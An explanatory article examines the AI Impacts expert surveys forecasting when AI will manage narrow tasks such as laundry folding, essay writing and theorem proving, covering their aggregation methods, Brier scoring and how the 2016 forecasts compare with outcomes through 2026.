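# Expert forecasts of when AI will manage specific tasks, and their worth as a starting point for debate

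## What the surveys ask and what "better than nothing" means

Forecasts of AI tasks are estimates of when machines will be able to do a particular thing, such as fold laundry, transcribe a noisy conversation or prove a new theorem. Researchers call each of these a narrow task, or a milestone, to distinguish it from human-level ability in general. The best-known forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series of questionnaires that the research group AI Impacts sent to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

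People mostly quote the survey results as dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing high-school essays. Each date is the year by which the surveyed researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% probability. The modest argument for using such dates is that they are better than nothing. That may well be right, but it depends on what the researchers were forecasting and what counts as "nothing".

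### The three surveys

All three surveys went to people who had recently published at leading venues for AI research. The first two drew on NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML, the big machine-learning conferences. The third added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% | 32 |
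| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the last two surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the latest answers came in. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND from early 2026. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a 2019 survey of similar people in *Forecasting AI Progress*. It does not fit into the series because Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

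The response rates are ordinary for a survey of this size, though they look low. Any differences between the people who replied and those who didn't matter more. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of the two groups, people working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most such differences had no clear link with people's answers about general human-level AI, but Grace and colleagues did not check this for tasks such as laundry or poker. The shortage of industry people is a slight problem for the task questions in particular, since the answers depend on what the richest laboratories could do.

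The headline sample sizes also overstate how many people contributed to any one forecast, because each respondent saw only four tasks, picked at random. In 2016, 30 people gave forecasts for laundry, 42 for the school essay and 24 for the video game StarCraft 2. By 2023, each task had around 250 respondents.

The 2016 questionnaire, preserved as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, had an estimated completion time of 12 minutes and asked respondents to "please just give us your current best guesses". In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when general human-level AI would arrive. A task date from these surveys therefore summarizes quick guesses by people who know the technology well but mostly don't forecast for a living.

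### "Feasible", done and in use

The task descriptions run from one line to a long paragraph with footnotes. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives all 32 of the original ones. Here are five, the first two word for word and the others very lightly rephrased:

- "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."
- "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker."
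- Transcribe human speech in a variety of accents, with noise in the background, as well as a typical human can.
- Write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, for example on how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.
- Prove theorems, routinely and autonomously, that top mathematics journals would publish today, and come up with the theorems too.

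The standard of comparison varies by task. It may be an average shop employee, a typical listener or the winner of a tournament. The short labels used in charts and newspapers leave out much of this detail. The last item becomes "Math Research", which omits "routinely" and the requirement that the machine find its own theorems. Translation was distorted more. The question was about a machine roughly as good as a bilingual person with no skill at translating, but in their 2017 abstract Grace and colleagues listed translation among the activities in which AI "will outperform humans".

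That abstract also omits the most important word in the question, "feasible". AI Impacts told respondents to count a task as feasible when at least one of the richest laboratories would need under a year to get a machine to do it, and to ignore whether any laboratory would bother. Their answers therefore don't predict when a machine will do the task. All three surveys used the same wording.

So the laundry task has at least three dates. It is feasible when a top laboratory could build the folding robot within a year, done when somebody has built one and shown that it keeps up with the shop employee, and in use when shops have bought it. These dates can be far apart, and for some tasks the second may never come. For example, the list also includes a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, and every laboratory that could build one might choose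 to work on something else.

This makes it awkward to judge the forecasts as right or wrong. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose a researcher said in 2016 that a task would be feasible by 2022, and a laboratory first demonstrated it in the summer of 2023 after ten months of work. By the survey's definition, the researcher may have been right or off by a few months. Judged by the date of the demonstration, the forecast was more than half a year too early. Scoring forecasts by public demonstrations therefore tends to make them look more premature than they were, though it is hard to see what else a scorer could do. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts, counted only milestones that somebody had publicly met and listed this among the caveats.

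The definition also leaves out cost. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI Narrow AI task forecast timeline* (2017) describes the answers as dates when tasks become "automatable", but the questionnaire uses that word in a separate set of questions about whole occupations, such as truck driver or surgeon, where it means that machines do the job "better and more cheaply than human workers". The narrow-task questions have no such condition, so a robot that folded shirts perfectly at a thousand dollars a shirt would qualify.

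### Scoring a probability

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for every task. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the task being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimate the chance of it being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The choice between these wordings changes the dates, which is a problem in its own right. A forecast of "50% by 2022" can't be proved right or wrong by what happens to that one task in 2022. Only a collection of forecasts can turn out good or bad, and it can be good in two separate ways.

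Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 50%, about half occur, and of those given 90%, about nine in ten. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen than to those that don't. The usual single measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

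Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast whether each of ten tasks will be feasible by some deadline, and five turn out to be. Anna knows nothing about any of them and says 50% every time. Her calibration is perfect because half the tasks become feasible, but her forecasts have no discrimination, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben gives 80% to five tasks, four of which become feasible, and 20% to the other five, one of which does. He is as well calibrated as Anna, but his forecasts also indicate which tasks are more likely to become feasible, and his Brier score is 0.16.

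Another forecaster, Clara, gives a 30% chance to each of the five tasks that happen and 10% to each of the five that don't. She ranks every task that happens above every task that doesn't, but she is far too pessimistic, since everything she gave a 30% chance came true. Her Brier score is 0.25, the same as Anna's, even though Clara's forecasts would help someone who wants to know the order in which AI will manage the tasks and Anna's would not.

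Checks of this sort need forecasts whose dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting general human-level AI, but the shortage is less severe for narrow tasks. In 2016 the combined answers gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and those ten years are now over. Thirty-two is a small number, though, and the tasks are not independent, since a single advance in language models could make the essay task and several question-answering tasks feasible at once.

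### What "nothing" could be

To say that a forecast is better than nothing is to compare it with something, and there are several candidates.

The easiest baseline to beat is a coin toss for each task, with heads counted as a forecast of 100% and tails as 0%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.5. Guessing 50% for everything takes no effort and does better, scoring 0.25, as Anna showed. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage graded a year of personal predictions about AI and got 0.22, which Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, described as "slightly better than chance". Levermore calculated a score of 0.21 for the 2016 expert forecasts.

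But another constant guess can score better than 50%. If three tasks in ten come true, a person who says 30% for every task also scores 0.21 without knowing anything about any of them, though that person would have needed to know beforehand that the share would be three in ten. Still, a score in the low 0.20s can look good or uninformative depending on which constant guess it is compared with.

In a real argument, the alternative to a forecast is usually what each speaker already believes, not a coin flip. Such hunches vary in quality. Brundage's account is useful because he was well informed and checked his predictions against what happened. They were most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend. They were less accurate where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a vague sense that a subfield was hot. Most people with views on AI have less than that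 to base them on.

People also misjudge how unusual their own hunches are. AI Impacts found in 2016 that more than half of the researchers it asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But their forecasts varied widely. The combined forecast of those who took their first degree in Asia reached 50% after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. A published median at least lets someone find out that they are an outlier, even if the median is wrong.

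Extrapolation from past data is a harder baseline for expert forecasts to beat. Grace and colleagues raised this problem in 2017, citing a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They replied that long-run technical progress has often been more regular than politics, and that averages of many guesses usually beat a guess picked at random. Both are fair grounds for hope, but if progress is that regular, extrapolation may work well without the experts.

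The last candidate is a debate without dates, where one side says "soon", the other says "not for a long time", and neither can be shown to be wrong. Such a debate produces no forecasts that could be given a Brier score, so it can't be compared with the surveys on accuracy. A survey median can still serve as a shared baseline, letting people say how far they depart from it and why. Sarma and colleagues see a similar value in forecasts of general AI. They advise planners to use them to lay out scenarios worth preparing for, not as single dates to plan around. The danger is that a bad date pulls everyone's estimates towards it, in which case the vaguer debate might have been better.

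A forecast can do better than one of these alternatives and worse than another. Clara's Brier score is no better than that of a constant 50% forecast, but she would contribute the most to a discussion of which kinds of work machines will take on first. Anna would add nothing to that discussion, even though she scores much better than a constant 50%.

The people who run the surveys claim less for them than many who quote them. Grace and colleagues write that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth but can supply "one important piece of the puzzle", alongside trend extrapolation, economic models, prediction markets and the judgement of professional forecasters. They note that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that answers to many questions differ so much that most must be wrong. They also note that the respondents are familiar with the technology and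 that averages of noisy guesses have done well in other fields. They leave open how informative the averages are in this one.

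## How individual answers become one median date

The 2016 survey's date for AI to write a good high-school essay, 2026, comes from a calculation that turns each person's three answers into a curve, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Among those who were asked to name years, however, the middle answer for a 50% chance was seven years, or 2023.

Each forecaster's answers about the laundry task in the 2023 survey, for example, form three pairs of a year and a probability. Each pair is a point on a graph, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis.

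### Removing and repairing answers

In 2023, 206 people gave at least one answer in which the probability fell over time, such as 40% within 10 years and 30% within 20. This is impossible because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Some people had probably read the three probabilities as shares of a total, so Grace and colleagues removed both the falling answers and any answers that added up to 100% from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. They also removed incomplete answers and answers without a usable number. Assuming these categories don't overlap, they dropped about 1,360 of the 17,793 answers to all the questions about dates, or just under 8%, compared with about 4% in 2022.

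The researchers corrected other answers. Someone who typed "2033" when asked for a number of years almost certainly meant 10, so they subtracted 2023 from any number between 2000 and 3000. An intended answer of 2,500 years would be wrongly recorded as 477, but there can't be many such answers.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced answers of "never" or "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. In 2022, they had used the longest time that any other respondent gave. They report that the size of the number makes no difference. This is because they average probabilities, not years. Someone who says "never" adds roughly 0% to the average for 2030, 2050 and 2100, whether the replacement is a million years or a hundred million.

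Averaging the years themselves would give a misleading result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a statistical reanalysis of the 2023 survey, reports that the median answer for a 50% chance of every occupation being automated was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. Three people answering "never" in a group of fewer than 400 are enough to produce a mean that large.

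### From three points to a curve

The next step is to give each person a probability for every year, not just three, because half the sample named years and the other half gave probabilities. Someone who named 10 years for a 50% chance and 25 years for a 90% chance has not given a probability for 20 years, so their answers can't be averaged directly with those of someone who did.

Grace and colleagues fill the gaps with a gamma curve, a standard curve that starts at 0% in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%:

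F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Only two numbers can be adjusted. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape, k, determines how it bends. For each person, a computer finds the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible:

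squared error = Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is the probability in one of the person's three points and tᵢ is the corresponding number of years. Respondents never saw the resulting curves.

For each year, the analysts average everyone's probabilities, weighting each person equally. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the result the "aggregate forecast", and the published date is the year when that forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same method.

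An example with two imaginary experts shows what the averaging does. Dan gives a task a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5 and 90% within 15. Eva gives the same probabilities for 10, 30 and 80 years. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that each person's probability rises in a straight line between these points.

- After 10 years, Dan is at 70% and Eva at 10%, so the average is 40%.
- After 15 years, Dan is at 90% and Eva at 20%, so the average is 55%.
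- The average reaches 50% after about 13.3 years, when Dan is at 83% and Eva at 17%.

The midpoint between Dan's 50% date, 5 years, and Eva's, 30 years, is 17.5 years. The combined date is earlier, at 13.3 years, because by 17.5 years Dan's probability is already above 90%, while Eva's has reached 25%. Neither of them thinks the chance after 13.3 years is close to 50%.

With least-squares gamma curves instead of straight lines, the combined date is about 11 years. So with only two experts, the choice of curve moves the date by more than two years. A shift that large with 250 experts would be a serious problem.

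### Why the gamma curve fits badly and why it hardly matters

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two of a person's points, but usually not all three. If a gamma curve matches Dan's 10% after 2 years and 50% after 5, it reaches 90% after about 10 years, whereas Dan said 15. The least-squares curve fits all three points approximately, giving roughly 13%, 47% and 95% where Dan said 10%, 50% and 90%.

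Dan's case is fairly mild. When Adamczewski checked the fits for real respondents, the typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases the curve passed through two of the points and completely missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

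Squared error allows this because it treats a gap of ten percentage points as equally bad everywhere. Moving someone from 90% to 99.98% costs about as much as moving them from 50% to 60%, although the first change turns a reasonable doubt into near-certainty. Adamczewski recommends a different measure of error, called log loss:

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

The last term grows without limit as the curve approaches 100% at a point where the person gave a lower probability. By this measure, changing someone's 90% to 99.98% is more than 25 times as bad as changing their 50% to 60%. Minimising log loss therefore spreads the misfit over the three points rather than fitting one of them very badly.

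Even with log loss, a gamma curve can't pass through three arbitrary points, so Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves of his own proprietary design, which always do. Neither log loss nor these curves changed the combined forecast much, nor did two other standard families of curves, the Weibull and the generalised gamma.

Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, except that most of the fits were acceptable. Rough arithmetic helps explain it. If a curve gives one respondent 99.98% instead of 90%, the average of 250 people rises by only 0.04 percentage points. Even if 15% of respondents had errors of that size, all in the same direction, the average would shift by 1.5 points. The errors also occur mostly where a person's probability is near 10% or 90%, and some cancel out.

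He ran these checks on the questions about general human-level AI and on four occupations, not on the 39 tasks. The result probably holds for the tasks too, because their answers went through the same procedure and each task had about 250 respondents. This is less certain for 2016, when some tasks had fewer than 30 respondents and a few bad fits could have more effect.

### Averages and medians of the curves

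The choice of how to combine the curves matters more. Instead of the average probability for each year, one can take the middle one.

Suppose a third expert, Finn, joins Dan and Eva and gives 10%, 50% and 90% for 5, 10 and 20 years. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after 12 years. The median curve reaches 50% after 10 years, because it is the same as Finn's curve, which lies between the other two in every year. If Eva then changes her answer to "never", the average takes 13.75 years to reach 50%, but the median curve doesn't change.

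With Eva's original answers, the two curves differ much more at their early and late ends than in the middle. The median curve goes from 10% to 90% between years 5 and 20. The average reaches 10% after about 3 years because of Dan's answers, and Eva's keep it below 90% until at least year 55. If one respondent in ten says "never", the average can't rise above 90% in any year.

In all six questions for which Adamczewski compared the methods, the median curve started below the average and later overtook it, so it implied more certainty about when the event would happen. For general human-level AI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the averaged forecast reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. His preferred method gives a very similar year for 50%, but different years for low and high probabilities.

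His headline date is nevertheless 2073. Most of the 26-year increase comes not from better statistics but from a separate decision to pool the question about all tasks with the one about all occupations, which got much later answers. Questions about single tasks have no such counterpart, so this part of the reanalysis doesn't affect the dates for laundry or essays.

It is not obvious whether the median or the average is the better way to combine answers. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and says he chose it for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. It also reduces the influence of people who misread the question or typed something silly. With the average, a well-informed minority still counts.

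Statisticians have proposed a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the method multiplies the odds from all n people and takes the nth root. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, though that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

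But the method fails on the survey data, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined odds zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. One fix is to set a lower and an upper limit and move any probability outside them to the nearer limit. Adamczewski found that limits of 10% and 90% give roughly the same result as the ordinary average. In effect, the published method treats a researcher who gives 0.1% much like one who gives 10%. This discards a lot of information, especially since half the respondents had to name years for exactly 10% and 90%.

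### Two numbers called "the median"

Anyone who compares dates from different write-ups has to watch out for a simpler problem. "Median" can mean the middle respondent's answer, or the point where the combined curve reaches 50%. On its page about the 2016 survey, AI Impacts lists the middle answers and explains that the medians in the 2017 paper are of the other kind. Here are both for eight tasks, in years from 2016, with the combined figures from Grace and colleagues:

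| Task | Middle answer for a 50% chance | Combined curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 7 | 9.6 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| Transcribe speech | 10 | 7.8 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 14.8 |
| Write a bestseller | 30 | 33 |
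| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 43.4 |

For laundry it makes no difference which median one quotes. For Go it makes a difference of nine years.

The two columns differ in whose answers they include as well as in their arithmetic. The middle answers in the table come only from people who named years, not from those who gave probabilities for set periods. About half of the 42 people who saw the Go task named years. Among the rest, the middle answer was only a 10% chance within ten years and 25% within twenty. The combined curve includes both groups, and people who give probabilities for set periods tend to be more cautious.

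The choice of median also changes the overall impression the survey gives. The median answers of respondents who named years gave 28 of the 32 tasks, rather than 20, at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

That count is fragile, though, because people like round numbers. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for when AI would have a 50% chance of managing the task was exactly 10 years, so these medians don't show which of the 15 will come first. The combined curves do separate them, from 7.8 years for transcribing speech to 14.8 for working out physical laws. But with around 40 respondents per task, the smaller gaps in that ranking could easily be due to chance.

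Published dates use both kinds of median. The dates in the 2017 abstract come from the combined curves, while AI Impacts' interactive timeline of the same tasks shows the median answers. Levermore also graded the median answers, so his Brier score of 0.21 does not apply to the dates that newspapers quoted. The 2016 survey's date for a 50% chance of general human-level AI is 2061 by the combined curve and 2057 by the median answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives it as 2058.

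### How much disagreement one date hides

A combined forecast can reach 50% at the same date whether every expert thinks the chance is even or half are sure it will happen by then and the other half are sure it won't. For the automation of every occupation, the answers were fairly close to the second case. When Adamczewski plotted individual forecasts for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

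The charts in the survey papers don't make such splits easy to see. Grace and colleagues draw a bar through each task's date, from the year the combined curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. The bar reflects each expert's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between experts, so it isn't the range containing the middle half of their dates. If all 250 respondents had given identical answers, the bar would still be wide as long as each of them was unsure.

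For general human-level AI, the charts also have a shaded band labelled a 95% confidence interval. Analysts produce such a band by drawing thousands of new samples from the existing respondents and seeing how much the average changes. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that it narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people replied, not because researchers had come to agree. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

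A better measure of disagreement is the range covered by the middle half of individual answers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Adamczewski did not calculate it for any of the 39 tasks, though anyone could do so from the anonymised answers, which are public. The closest case he gives is an occupation, retail salesperson. When respondents were asked in 2023 how likely it was that machines could fully take over this job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%, and 70% of them fell between 10% and 98%. Every respondent saw the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the spread.

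Experts may agree more about when AI will fold laundry than about when it will take over a whole occupation, but the published median dates don't show whether they do. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of individual answers in every chart and, where there is no room for a chart, giving the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance. For machines taking over all tasks or occupations, his dates are 2048 and 2103. Even these two dates leave out much of the disagreement, because the middle half of his experts put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

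## How the 2016 forecasts compare with what happened

A median forecast can be right even when the individual forecasts differ widely. In 2023, two people separately graded all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and concluded that the researchers had done well. The researchers did well mostly at predicting how many tasks AI would manage, and much less well at predicting which ones. The ten-year mark has since passed, and the later record looks worse.

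### Levermore's scoring

Levermore, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, started from the median answers of the people who had named years. He graded the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. A task counts as feasible if a top lab could manage it within a year, so he compared what labs had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey.

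Few of the answers fall exactly on five and a half years, so he rounded down. For writing simple Python programs, the middle answers were 10% after 3 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20, and he treated this as a forecast of 10%. He describes rounding the few forecasts below 10% up to 10%. His table of tasks then comes down to this:

| Forecast for 5.5 years | Tasks | Judged done |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
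| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score follows directly:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

About 70% of the total comes from the six tasks that AI managed despite a 10% forecast: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open-ended question, explaining moves in a game, and turning a video of a scene into a video of the same scene from a different angle.

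Levermore estimated by eye that the researchers had expected AI to manage about 9 tasks. He judged that it had managed 10, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He thought his rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Using straight lines between each forecast's three points instead gives an expected number of 9.2 and a Brier score of 0.22.

The original version of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) gave the forecasts a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed StarCraft from done to not done and explaining a game's moves from not done to done, which left the number of completed tasks at 10. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The other task had a 10% forecast, and changing its grade raised the overall score by 0.025. That is a large change from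 a single disputed grade, since guessing 50% for every task scores only 0.25.

### Right about how many, vague about which

Nobody else had forecast the same 32 tasks, so Levermore created forecasts for comparison by altering the researchers' dates. The researchers would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Even a factor of 1.2 made the score worse, at 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones.

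These penalties may be too large. His rounding rule, applied to the published answers as he describes it, gives about 0.24 for the dates stretched by a factor of 1.5 and 0.25 for the dates shrunk by the same factor. Both are still worse than 0.21, so the overall timing was about right.

He also shuffled the dates, giving each task the forecast for some other task, and got 0.31. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the researchers knew which tasks would come first, because it was a single random shuffle and scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so the difference could plausibly be due to luck.

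A constant forecast makes the same point more simply. The following arithmetic isn't Levermore's. If a share f of the tasks happens and someone gives every task the same probability p, the Brier score is:

f × (1 − p)² + (1 − f) × p²

The best constant forecast is p = f, here 10/32 or about 31%, which scores 0.215. The researchers' forecasts score 0.2125, so hundreds of experts, answering separately about tasks such as poker, laundry, Python and theorems, did almost no better than someone who gave each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance.

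Nobody could have known in 2016 which single probability would score best if given to every task, and someone who had chosen 67% would have scored 0.34. But the researchers' expected total was about 9 out of 32, and giving every task that probability, about 28%, scores 0.216. The researchers estimated the overall pace well, though their separate dates for each task added very little to that estimate.

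AI had done four of the eight tasks that the researchers gave at least an even chance (50%), compared with six of the other 24 (25%). That difference is useful if it's real, but with so few tasks it might not be.

### Alexander's grading and the disputes

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same tasks by the year AI first managed each one. He found that the researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He was most impressed by the forecast for the high-school essay, which had a 50% date of 2023 and which he graded as done that year. He was less impressed after looking at the 2022 survey, whose respondents gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already managed.

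The balance of six late tasks and six early ones is a weaker result than it sounds. In his table, 11 tasks had 50% dates of 2023 or earlier. Five of those were done, all within about a year of the date, and six weren't. Another six tasks were done ahead of their dates, for a total of 11. The late and early tasks are equal in number whenever as many tasks are done as were due, so this is the same success that Levermore found. The balance would be just as even if none of the 11 due tasks had been done and 11 others had been done early.

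Alexander also reports only one result outside the researchers' 90% range, for the video game Angry Birds. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2022, and it did not. But the 90% date had passed for only three tasks by 2023, so at most two others could have missed theirs.

The two lists of completed tasks are identical except for the essay. When Levermore did his grading, ChatGPT had been public for about three months, and he could find no essay written entirely by AI that had earned a high mark. Commenters on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* on the forum LessWrong tried to settle whether AI could write such an essay by using the survey's example question about whaling. A history teacher gave ChatGPT's answer 5 out of 9. She praised the grammar and the structure of the argument but wanted deeper analysis. Another commenter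 cited a philosophy professor who had judged a student's ChatGPT paper the best in the class, but the student might have done part of the work.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Levermore wrote in the same discussion that he thought it met the standard. He did not change his grade because GPT-4 came out after his cut-off. He conceded that OpenAI seemed to have finished the model by February, which would make the essay feasible in time by the survey's definition.

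Although Alexander admired the essay task most, counting it as a success worsens the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, because their rounded forecast for it was 10%. The best constant forecast, which now gives every task a probability of 11/32, scores 0.23. Rounding explains part of the researchers' worse score, since a straight line between their points gives the essay 38%. With straight lines used for every task, the researchers score 0.22 and the constant forecast 0.23. Neither result suggests that the researchers knew much about which tasks would come first.

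Other disputes were about how literally to read a task. In the full descriptions that Grace and colleagues published, the system that writes Python is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by a method called quicksort. Language models are trained on many quicksort programs, so a model passes if "given" refers only to what the user supplies in the request, but no model trained on public code can pass if it includes the training data. The task of learning to sort long lists refers to a particular kind of neural network from 2015, and it isn't clear whether a faster method of a different kind should count.

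Whether AI has managed the StarCraft task depends on who counts as "the best human players". AlphaStar, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019 but couldn't reliably beat the champions. No one writing these task descriptions in 2016 could have foreseen all of these questions, but the gradings depend on the answers.

### The tasks in December 2026

For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent among those who named years gave AI a 50% chance of managing the task by 2026 or earlier. The table gives the median dates and each task's current status. Completion years up to 2023 come from Alexander. "Not shown" means no public demonstration is known, and "unclear" means no public test matches the survey's wording closely enough to decide.

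| Task | 50% date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, code and text** | | |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | Done, 2026 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | Done, 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | Done, 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | Done, 2022 (disputed) |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | Unclear |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | Done, 2022 |
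| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Done, 2022 |
| Answer questions without a definite answer | 2026 | Done, 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | Done, 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2023 | Done since 2023 |
| Decode a new language from one parallel text | 2036 | Unclear |
| Write a bestseller | 2046 | Not shown |
| **Images, speech and music** | | |
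| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 | Done, 2021 |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 2024 | Unclear |
| Make a video from a new angle | 2026 | Done, 2021 |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | Done, 2022 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | Unclear |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | Unclear |
| Provide telephone banking | 2022 | Unclear |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | Close |
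| Imitate a particular singer's songs | 2026 | Unclear |
| **Games** | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Done, 2019 |
| Explain a machine's moves | 2026 | Done, 2022 |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not shown |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 2021 | Not shown |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | Not shown |
| Beat the best at Go with human-sized practice | 2024 | Not shown |
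| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Unclear |
| Play a random game like a novice after 10 minutes | 2026 | Unclear |
| **Robots** | | |
| Fold laundry | 2021 | Close |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | Done, 2026 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Not shown |

That makes 15 tasks done, two close, six not shown and nine unclear. AI isn't obviously bad at most of the unclear tasks, but some are hard to test. The telephone banking task requires a service as good as a human operator's that doesn't annoy customers more, and a bank would have to run a careful comparison to find out whether AI can provide it. Recognising an object after seeing one picture of it is hard to test because current models have learned from so many images that it is difficult to find an object they haven't already seen.

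### Mathematics and text

The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard exam for undergraduates, in 2051. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's theorem-proving system took the December 2025 exam, receiving the problems from an official proctor as each half began. It solved all 12, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the best of 4,335 human entrants scored 110 out of 120, and the median score was 2.

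The system had finished only eight problems when the exam ended, which would have been worth 80 points, well short of the best student's score. But the survey's description has no time limit, so the forecast was about 26 years too late. At least one other system, built on general-purpose language models, has also solved all 12 problems.

The forecast date for proving publishable theorems was 2066, which was about 40 years too late. As of 2026, AI systems have proved many new results, including answers to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A strict grader could still object that the task description also requires the machine to come up with the theorems, and people posed many of the problems that AI has solved. Even so, it would be unreasonable to count this as a task that AI can't do.

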